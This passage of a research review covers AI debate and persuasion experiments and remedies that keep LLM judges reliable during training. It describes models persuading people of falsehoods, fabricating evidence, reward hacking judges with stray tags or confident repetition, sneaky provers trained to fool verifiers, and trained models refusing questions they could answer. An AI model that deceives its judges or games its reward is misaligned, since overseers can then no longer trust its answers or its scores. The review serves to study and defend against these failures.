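| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | 1.5 times higher |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | 2.0 times higher |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 1.4 times lower |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 1.9 times lower |

Claude did more harm when deceptive (15.1 percentage points) than good when honest (12.2). It also beat the human persuaders by more when arguing for wrong answers (7.3 points) than for right ones (4.4). This suggests that a stronger persuader helps wrong answers more than right ones.

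However, people working alone already got 70% of the questions right, so an honest persuader could add at most 30 points, while a deceptive one could take away 70. The odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, are less sensitive to this ceiling. By that measure, honest and deceptive persuasion were about equally effective. Claude roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when it was honest and halved them when it was deceptive. In both cases, its effect on the odds was about a third stronger than a human persuader's.

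Khan and colleagues measured gains in consultancy by win rate, so the same ceiling may explain some of the false side's larger gain there. The ceiling has little effect on their measure of honest advantage in debate, which uses Elo ratings, because those ratings express odds.

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions was less favorable to honest persuasion. Honest persuasion raised the share of correct answers from 75.3% to 83.6%, a 1.7-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer. Deception cut the share to 57.8%, a 2.2-fold decrease in the odds.

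Claude's heavier use of words such as "completely" and "totally" was associated with part of its lead over people, though the analysis can't show that the words caused it. A persuader can sound certain about either answer, which may be why this advantage didn't favor true answers over false ones.

Repeated contact did favor honest arguments. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each further question, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they agreed with Claude less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%), apparently because they had noticed it arguing for a wrong answer.

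### How the choice of questions changes the result

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that truth had an advantage only under certain conditions. In each of its four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer. On the first four, a "helpful" advisor always defended the right answer and an "unhelpful" one the wrong answer. On the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant.

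In the third experiment, some participants never learned the correct answers. On the fifth question, when both advisors defended a wrong answer, the one that had always been wrong before persuaded 48% of these participants, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%. These figures compare the advisors' track records, not true and false arguments, and the difference could easily be due to chance. When participants got feedback after each question, the advisor that had been right persuaded 67% and the one that had been wrong persuaded 21%. People could learn whom to distrust only if they were told the answers, and human raters who judge work they can't check don't get that feedback.

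The first and fourth experiments properly compare true and false claims, because the advisor's last answer was right for about half of the participants. Everyone in these two experiments received feedback.

| Fifth question and advisor | Persuaded when the advisor was right | Persuaded when the advisor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure; GPT-4.5 | 76% | 82% |
| Participant confident; GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
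| Participant confident; another person | 65% | 33% |

In the first row, the researchers chose questions on which participants were least sure of their answers, with an average confidence of 21%. In the other two rows, average confidence was 90%. Truth had no advantage when participants were unsure. When they were confident, truth had a clear advantage with human advisors and a smaller one with GPT-5 that fell just short of statistical significance.

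The human and GPT-5 rows also give a rough measure of gain. The more persuasive advisor did 13 points better than the other when arguing for right answers and 30 points better when arguing for wrong ones. The gain for wrong answers was also larger in odds. Jones and colleagues suggest that truth's advantage may shrink as persuaders improve. But truth's advantage didn't differ by a statistically significant amount between the two advisors, so this experiment is weak evidence for a trend.

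Combining LLM conversations from all four experiments shows more clearly how truth's lead varied with people's confidence. The researchers used only the questions on which the advisor's track record couldn't bias the comparison. Truth led by about 1 point among people who were 50% confident and by about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

Most of that lead came from people who were initially right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of persuading them to accept a wrong answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were initially wrong, the chance of persuading them to accept the right answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

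These figures depend on what the listeners know as well as how good the arguments are. Because the advisor always disagreed, it argued for the truth only to people who were wrong and for falsehoods only to people who were right. A person who is confidently right often has a reason for the answer and can test the advisor's argument against it. The result is discouraging for using judges in training, because developers most need a judge's help on questions the judge can't already answer, and the advantage was close to zero on those questions.

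The questions were also unusually deceptive. People who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. In the experiments, about 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. False arguments would probably be less persuasive on questions where intuition is a better guide.

Still, true answers had an advantage beyond sounding more plausible, because the discussion itself seems to have exposed weaknesses in the false ones. Among people who received no feedback in the third experiment's earlier questions, advisors in conversation persuaded 81% when right and 48% when wrong. Advisors who sent a one-line answer without reasons persuaded 25% when right and 32% when wrong. The advisors' track records also differed, but track records had made no clear difference without feedback.

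### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a more even comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The average rating in the first study was 55, which left similar room for belief to rise or fall. A model then argued for or against the theory. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against one nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

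| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two rows, the model moved belief about as far in one direction as in the other, on average. This agrees with what Jones and colleagues found for people who were unsure of their answers. But arguing against a theory produced more very large changes of mind. In the first study, 16% of participants who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

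The newer models, Claude, Gemini and Grok, moved belief by an average of about 20 points in each direction, compared with about 12 for the standard GPT-4o. This is a rough measure of gain, because the models' ability wasn't the only difference. Their prompts explicitly allowed them to invent evidence, and the participants came from a separate sample. But whatever made the newer models more persuasive seems to have helped both sides about equally.

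Among the three models, those that lied more did not persuade more. When promoting conspiracy theories, Gemini made the most false claims (89% of its claims) and raised belief the least, while Claude made the fewest (41%) and raised belief the most.

Instructing the model to be accurate did give truth an advantage. It reduced the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by about two thirds, while arguing against them stayed roughly as effective. Among the claims made in favor of the theories, the share that were clearly false fell from 23% with the standard model to 6%. In 15% of the conversations where the model was told to be accurate and to argue for a theory, it didn't argue for it, and participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, partly by selecting true facts that gave a misleading impression.

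This helps answer whether false claims make a model more persuasive or are just a by-product of making so many claims, a question that Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments left open. The answer seems to depend on the side being argued. Being accurate made the side with better evidence only slightly less persuasive, but it removed most of the other side's effect. Removing false claims should therefore weaken honest persuasion only slightly.

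However, a prompt may not be enough to preserve this advantage in training, since Wei and colleagues' simulated prosecutors fabricated evidence despite instructions to be honest.

After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first study, belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to below its original level. This suggests that a reply can undo the effect of a false argument, as supporters of debate would hope. But the test favored the correction, since participants knew which side had been false and that side had no chance to respond.

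### An advantage for truth or a reluctance to lie?

Costello and colleagues also instructed GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, but belief in them fell by 14 points. The model followed the instruction in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. An experimenter who looked only at the changes in belief might therefore greatly overestimate truth's advantage.

The same problem can take less obvious forms in any experiment that assigns a model a false position. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, note that models trained on human feedback often refuse to argue for incorrect answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, LLM advisors abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of conversations when it was wrong, but in only one of 1,467 when it was right. Nearly half of these concessions came from a single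 question, about when a sourdough starter that doubles every day would be half its final size. Excluding them left truth's overall advantage just short of statistical significance, though its link with confidence remained.

Training could remove an advantage of this kind. Suppose listeners accept 60% of arguments for either answer, but the model gives up in a fifth of the cases where its answer is wrong. It will then win 60% of the time when right and 48% when wrong, a lead of 12 points for the truth. If a developer then rewards the model for winning, training will discourage giving up, which never earns a reward. The lead will disappear even though the model's arguments for the truth are as good as before.

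Training seems able to remove this reluctance, since the critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate training largely stopped conceding. Reluctance also varies between models. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, whereas earlier LLM advisors had conceded in 4.6% of conversations when defending wrong answers to the same questions.

Experiments with known answers can't easily separate truth from what the model believes, because a capable model usually believes the right answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using 145 moral and other subjective questions. They asked four models for their opinion on each question several times and kept the questions on which every model's answer was stable. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against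 their own opinions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models had higher Elo ratings when defending their own opinion, and the same pattern appeared in consultancy. The questions had no correct answers, so the higher ratings can't have come from arguing for the truth. Honest arguments can therefore seem to have an advantage just because the model is arguing for what it already thinks.

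It is less clear that the models argued badly for views they rejected. The judge tended to pick the same position on a question regardless of who defended it, with about 85% agreement across debates. If the debaters and the judge had similar opinions, a debater defending its own view would often be defending the judge's view too. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated those against the debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models argue worse for what they don't believe. Carro and colleagues say their results support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could explain much of the pattern.

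Jiang and colleagues removed this reluctance in another way. They gave pairs of strong models difficult multiple-choice questions and used only those that exactly one of the two answered correctly. Each model then defended its own answer, so neither had to argue for something it had rejected. Across 12 combinations of judge, models and questions, weak LLM judges picked the right answer 49% of the time, no better than choosing between the two models at random. When the judges read arguments that the models had written separately, they were right 57% of the time.

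This is what we would expect if the honest advantage in other debates came mainly from reluctance, but the choice of questions could also explain it, because a wrong answer that has already convinced a strong model is probably easier than most to defend. The judges were also very weak, answering only about a fifth of the questions correctly on their own. Their accuracy after a debate ranged from 33% to 69%, so the average hides large differences between tasks.

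Evidence from human advisors is mixed too. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, advisors were least successful when arguing for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves, persuading 26% of participants. These questions may have been easier, because advisors always argued against the participant's answer, so both must originally have chosen the right one. The low rate may reflect this rather than any difficulty in defending what people don't believe. Advisors were most successful, at 74%, when arguing for the right answer after originally choosing a wrong one, so people can evidently make a good case for the truth without having believed it beforehand.

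Reluctance to argue for the false side could explain why true arguments start out ahead, but it does not explain well why their lead grows with optimization. Choosing the most persuasive of several arguments should filter out half-hearted ones, reducing the false side's handicap. The true side's growing lead in Khan and colleagues' debates therefore probably had another cause, such as having better quotes to choose from.

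### When both sides get the same optimization

Comparisons between people and models, or between older and newer models, can only suggest what would happen if a developer optimized one model to argue for both sides. A few experiments have tried this. Wen and colleagues, for example, trained a single model that defends both correct and incorrect programs.

In these experiments, the true side gained more only when it faced an opponent, and not always then. Without an opponent, the false side gained more in two cases, and neither side gained more than the other in the third. Wen and colleagues' judges could run tests on the programs, so letting a judge check the evidence doesn't guarantee the truth an advantage when nobody points out what to check.

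The experiments can't show whether having an opponent would be enough to keep honest arguments ahead if judges had no evidence to check. In the debates, judges usually had quotes from a hidden text or could see all the material themselves. Khan and colleagues tested arguments without quotes and found that the honest side's lead was smaller, but they used only one level of optimization, so their test can't show whether more optimization would increase or reverse that lead.

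Reedi and colleagues found a correlation between persuasive prompts and judge accuracy, which agrees with the results of Khan and colleagues' debates but is weaker evidence. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for correct verdicts, but it improved slowly, which is a reason for caution.

| Experiment | Optimization | Opponent | What the judge could check | Side that gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
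| Khan and colleagues, debate | Best-of-n; critique and refinement | Yes | Verified quotes | True |
| Arnesen and colleagues, debate | Training through self-play | Yes | Quotes from a hidden story | True, by a small amount |
| Radhakrishnan, debate without replies | Reinforcement learning; best-of-n | Yes | Verified quotes | No clear difference |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), debate | Best-of-4 | Yes | Varied; all the material in some tasks | No clear difference |
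| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Best-of-n; critique and refinement | No | Verified quotes | False |
| Arnesen and colleagues, consultancy | Training to persuade the judge | No | Quotes from a hidden story | No clear difference |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Reinforcement learning | No | The program, using their own tests | False |

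## Can a judge be kept reliable while models are optimized against it?

Critics and verified quotes help a judge by giving it more information. Other remedies limit optimization or change the judge itself.

### Penalizing drift from the starting model

With a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model π₀, the policy π maximizes the average of r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where r(y) is the judge's score for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). An answer's probability therefore increases with both its probability under the starting model and the judge's score, whether or not the answer is right.

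Suppose a trick is 10,000 times rarer than good answers in the starting model. With β = 0.1, the trick becomes as common as good answers if the judge scores it 0.92 points higher (0.1 × ln 10,000), a small margin on a scale from 0 to 9. A larger β raises the margin the trick needs but also limits honest improvements.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, drift penalties with strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 failed to stop reward hacking. Their algorithm rescales rewards, so the margin in the example doesn't carry over exactly. By contrast, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a case in which a drift penalty worked. A small judge scored solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy soon learned to raise its score with stray brackets and HTML tags. A drift penalty prevented most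 of this. Gradient regularization, which steers training away from regions where small changes to the weights change the reward sharply, also prevented most of it and gave better final accuracy than the penalty.

The judge in that experiment had the correct answer to each problem, so correct solutions could already score well and the tags could add little. Liu and colleagues' policies wrote open-ended answers and had no equally dependable way to get a top score honestly. This may explain the different results, since a penalty can make honest work the higher-scoring option only when hacking scores slightly better without it.

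A drift penalty can also miss a change that affects only one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a drift penalty throughout. In one case, they set the judge to accept only answers it was at least 98% sure of. During training, a Llama model correctly named twelve capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but the judge rejected eleven. Afterwards, on questions it had never trained on, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. It could still name 94% of the refused capitals when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

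Those few verdicts caused the refusals. When the researchers set the twelve verdicts by hand and changed nothing else, the refusal rate was 5% if they accepted all twelve answers and 90% if they rejected them all. The problem was not visible in the model's overall accuracy or overall refusal rate.

### Stopping at the peak

Gao and colleagues' drift penalty worked no better than stopping early, so a developer could instead end training when true quality peaks. But the judge's score doesn't show when that happens.

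*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it according to its own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the answer key. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise, because the model had learned to repeat its answer and call it the only logical conclusion. Stopping when accuracy peaked on a separate set of questions would have avoided the drop, but that requires questions with known answers.

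A few hundred such questions would be enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but could miss a slow decline. At 73% accuracy, the standard error on 500 questions is about 2 percentage points, as large as the gain from debate in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. A stopping point found with one judge may not suit another, since Liu and colleagues' larger judges took longer to fail.

Developers may be able to detect hacking during training without labels by monitoring the gradient, which measures how strongly the reward pushes the weights to change. In the gradient-regularization experiment, the gradient grew when hacking began. However, the researchers caution that this signal could mislead developers for some reward functions, and that regularizing the gradient could cause hacking with those functions.

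### Choosing less aggressively

The same problem arises in best-of-n. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that optimizing outputs for an imperfect score, without changing the model's weights, in many cases inevitably makes the outputs worse. A cautious version of best-of-n might pick at random from the highest-scoring tenth of the answers instead of always taking the top one.

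In the earlier example with two bell curves, 60% of arguments were true, but the scores of false ones varied more. The highest-scoring of 1,000 arguments is true only about 30% of the time, while one picked at random from the top 100 is true about 71% of the time. If the spreads are swapped, so that very high scores are trustworthy, picking at random from the top 100 instead of taking the highest scorer lowers accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

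Caution therefore appears to protect against losses while giving up little, though much of its benefit comes from searching less. In the first case, drawing just ten arguments and keeping the best would do about as well (72%). A developer without labels still has to guess how much searching the judge can withstand.

### Several judges

If judges make different mistakes, an answer that fools one may not fool the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. Averaging J judges divides the variance of the separate part by J and leaves the shared part as it was. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

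J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine LLM judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

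Taking the judges' lowest score is stricter than averaging their scores, because one low score can block a trick. It still fails when every judge makes the same mistake.

Some developers use disagreement between judges as a warning, but this can't detect errors that all the judges share. Suppose every judge overrates confident answers by two points. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions.

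Panels did help a little in their best-of-32 test, in which a very small model wrote 32 answers to each grade-school math problem and the judges' scores determined which one was picked. At least one of the 32 answers was right for about 37% of the problems. The best single judge picked a right answer for 7.5% of all problems, and averaging five judges' scores raised this to 10%. Taking the lowest score, or penalizing disagreement, gave 10.8%, too small a difference to favor either rule over averaging.

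Panels of judges have done worse against trained policies. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to math problems. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20%, but its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%. Zhou then had judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families mark the answers, and accepted an answer only if all three did.

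After training, this panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers over three runs. In one run, the rate rose from 44% before training to 55% after. Given the judges' individual false positive rates in that run, the panel would have accepted 24% before and 47% after if the judges had erred independently. Shared errors therefore explain part of the failure, but by the end the individual judges also accepted too many wrong answers for independence alone to make the panel reliable.

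Using the panel's unanimous vote as the training reward didn't help. The panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a larger Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%, while the policy's accuracy stayed the same. Rentschler and Roberts got a similar result when they averaged four judges. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

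Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers. Yue and Vance used a majority vote of five judges, which rejected the correct answer for ten or eleven of the twelve capitals of former states. After training, the models refused to name 85% to 95% of the capitals they could name before training.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou had more success by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer and to reject the policy's if unsure. A judge that works independently and accepts only a matching answer can accept a wrong answer only if it reached the same wrong answer itself, so a persuasive explanation no longer helps.

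Zhou also tested this as a training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and there was no sign of hacking over two rounds of training.

However, the judge could solve 93% of these problems, and Zhou had deliberately limited the policy's ability. A judge weaker than the policy would reject right answers that it couldn't find itself. In a best-of-16 test on programming problems, having an 8-billion-parameter judge answer first reduced its overestimate of the chosen programs from 38 points to 23, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's overestimate grew from 59 points to 64. The method also needs answers that a computer can compare, which rules out most open-ended work.

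Yue and Vance removed the judge. Before training, they sampled each model's answers to a question many times, and then rewarded the model for giving the most common answer, or for saying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. Because the samples were collected before training, the model couldn't earn more reward by becoming more persuasive. On new questions, this method scored within 0.2 points out of 100, on average, of training on the answer key, and the models still answered about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. This reward can only teach a model to use what it already knows, but that was enough here because even training on the answer key corrected only about one extra answer per hundred questions.

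### Training the judge against a deceiver

A judge could instead keep learning as the policy changes, but it has to learn which convincing answers are wrong. Updating it isn't enough. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the same model was both policy and judge, so the judge changed at every step, and it still came to accept wrong answers.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, train the judge on wrong answers written to fool it. The judge is a small *verifier*, and the policy is a much larger *prover* whose prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The researchers used grade-school mathematics problems, half for training each player. A round goes as follows:

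1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes several solutions to each problem in a randomly chosen role, and the verifier scores them.
3. A solution that scores below the average for its group gets a reward of −1. Above the average, a helpful prover gains the difference if its solution is right and loses it if wrong. For a sneaky prover, the signs are reversed.
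4. When the sneaky prover's wrong solutions become as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones, the round ends. Its solutions join the verifier's training data, and both players start again from their original weights.

The reward gives priority to being convincing. When it gave priority to the assigned role instead, the two provers quickly developed different styles, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style rather than check the mathematics.

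With the main reward, the sneaky prover generally needed more training in each round before it could fool the verifier. The researchers also trained separate attackers for up to 8,000 steps. Against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack worked after the first round of training. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4. An even smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

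### Whether people can check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was right, and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to be correct as on less optimized solutions. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end, they judged them as accurately as the starting model's solutions, though the prover solved many more problems.

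However, the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. The sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge. That result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. Both provers are the same model with different prompts, so if the result holds, the method improves the judge but also makes that model better at misleading people.

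The researchers also tried a simpler version, closer to ordinary judge retraining. They rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then added labelled examples of the prover's solutions to the verifier's training data. In later rounds, the verifier usually withstood more prover training. But people in the same pilot didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions, so making a judge harder to fool doesn't necessarily make answers easier for people to check.

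Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions so that a small verifier can check them, without changing the answers. The combined system was right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while a model trained with a version of the original game was right 22.3% of the time. That comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, since the researchers acknowledge that their version of the original game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

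### A small number of true answers

Prover-verifier games need correct answers throughout training, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Rentschler and Roberts kept accuracy from collapsing by putting the correct answer in the judge's prompt for only 10% of training problems. When they did this for 1% of problems, accuracy declined slightly.

The form of their reward may explain why so few labelled problems were enough. The reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability that the answer is right. Once the policy has learned to fool the judge, all its answers to an ordinary problem receive rewards close to zero, so they provide almost no training signal. On a problem where the judge has the correct answer, its probability might be 99% for a right answer and 1% for a wrong one, so their rewards differ by 4.6. The few labelled problems would then dominate training. If this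 is the reason, the method may work less well with algorithms that rescale the rewards for each problem, as Liu and colleagues' algorithm did.

### What each remedy requires

Adding judges can take a lot of hardware. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight processors each to train a policy, and another four to run a single reasoning judge. Five such judges would need 20 machines, and if their errors were as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's judges, they would be only about as reliable as two independent judges.

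| Remedy | True labels | Extra computation | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | Some, to choose its strength | Running a copy of the starting model | Hacking earns only slightly more than honest work |
| Early stopping | Enough to see accuracy peak | Very little | Labelled questions similar to the real task |
| Cautious best-of-n | Some, to choose how cautious to be | None | – |
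| Several judges | None | A full set of verdicts from each judge | Judges whose errors differ |
| Judge that answers first | None | One solution per problem | A judge that can solve the problems |
| Prover-verifier game | All training problems | Several rounds of training for both players | A verifier smaller than the prover, but not too small |
| True answers in the judge's prompt | 1% to 10% of training problems | Almost none | Labelled problems that expose the same tricks |

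Labels are often hardest to get on the tasks that most need a judge. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to labelled problems will also write them for unlabelled ones, but they trained on a single set of problems and didn't test this. Rentschler and Roberts drew their labelled and unlabelled problems from the same set, so their result doesn't show whether labels from an easy task would keep a judge reliable on a harder one.
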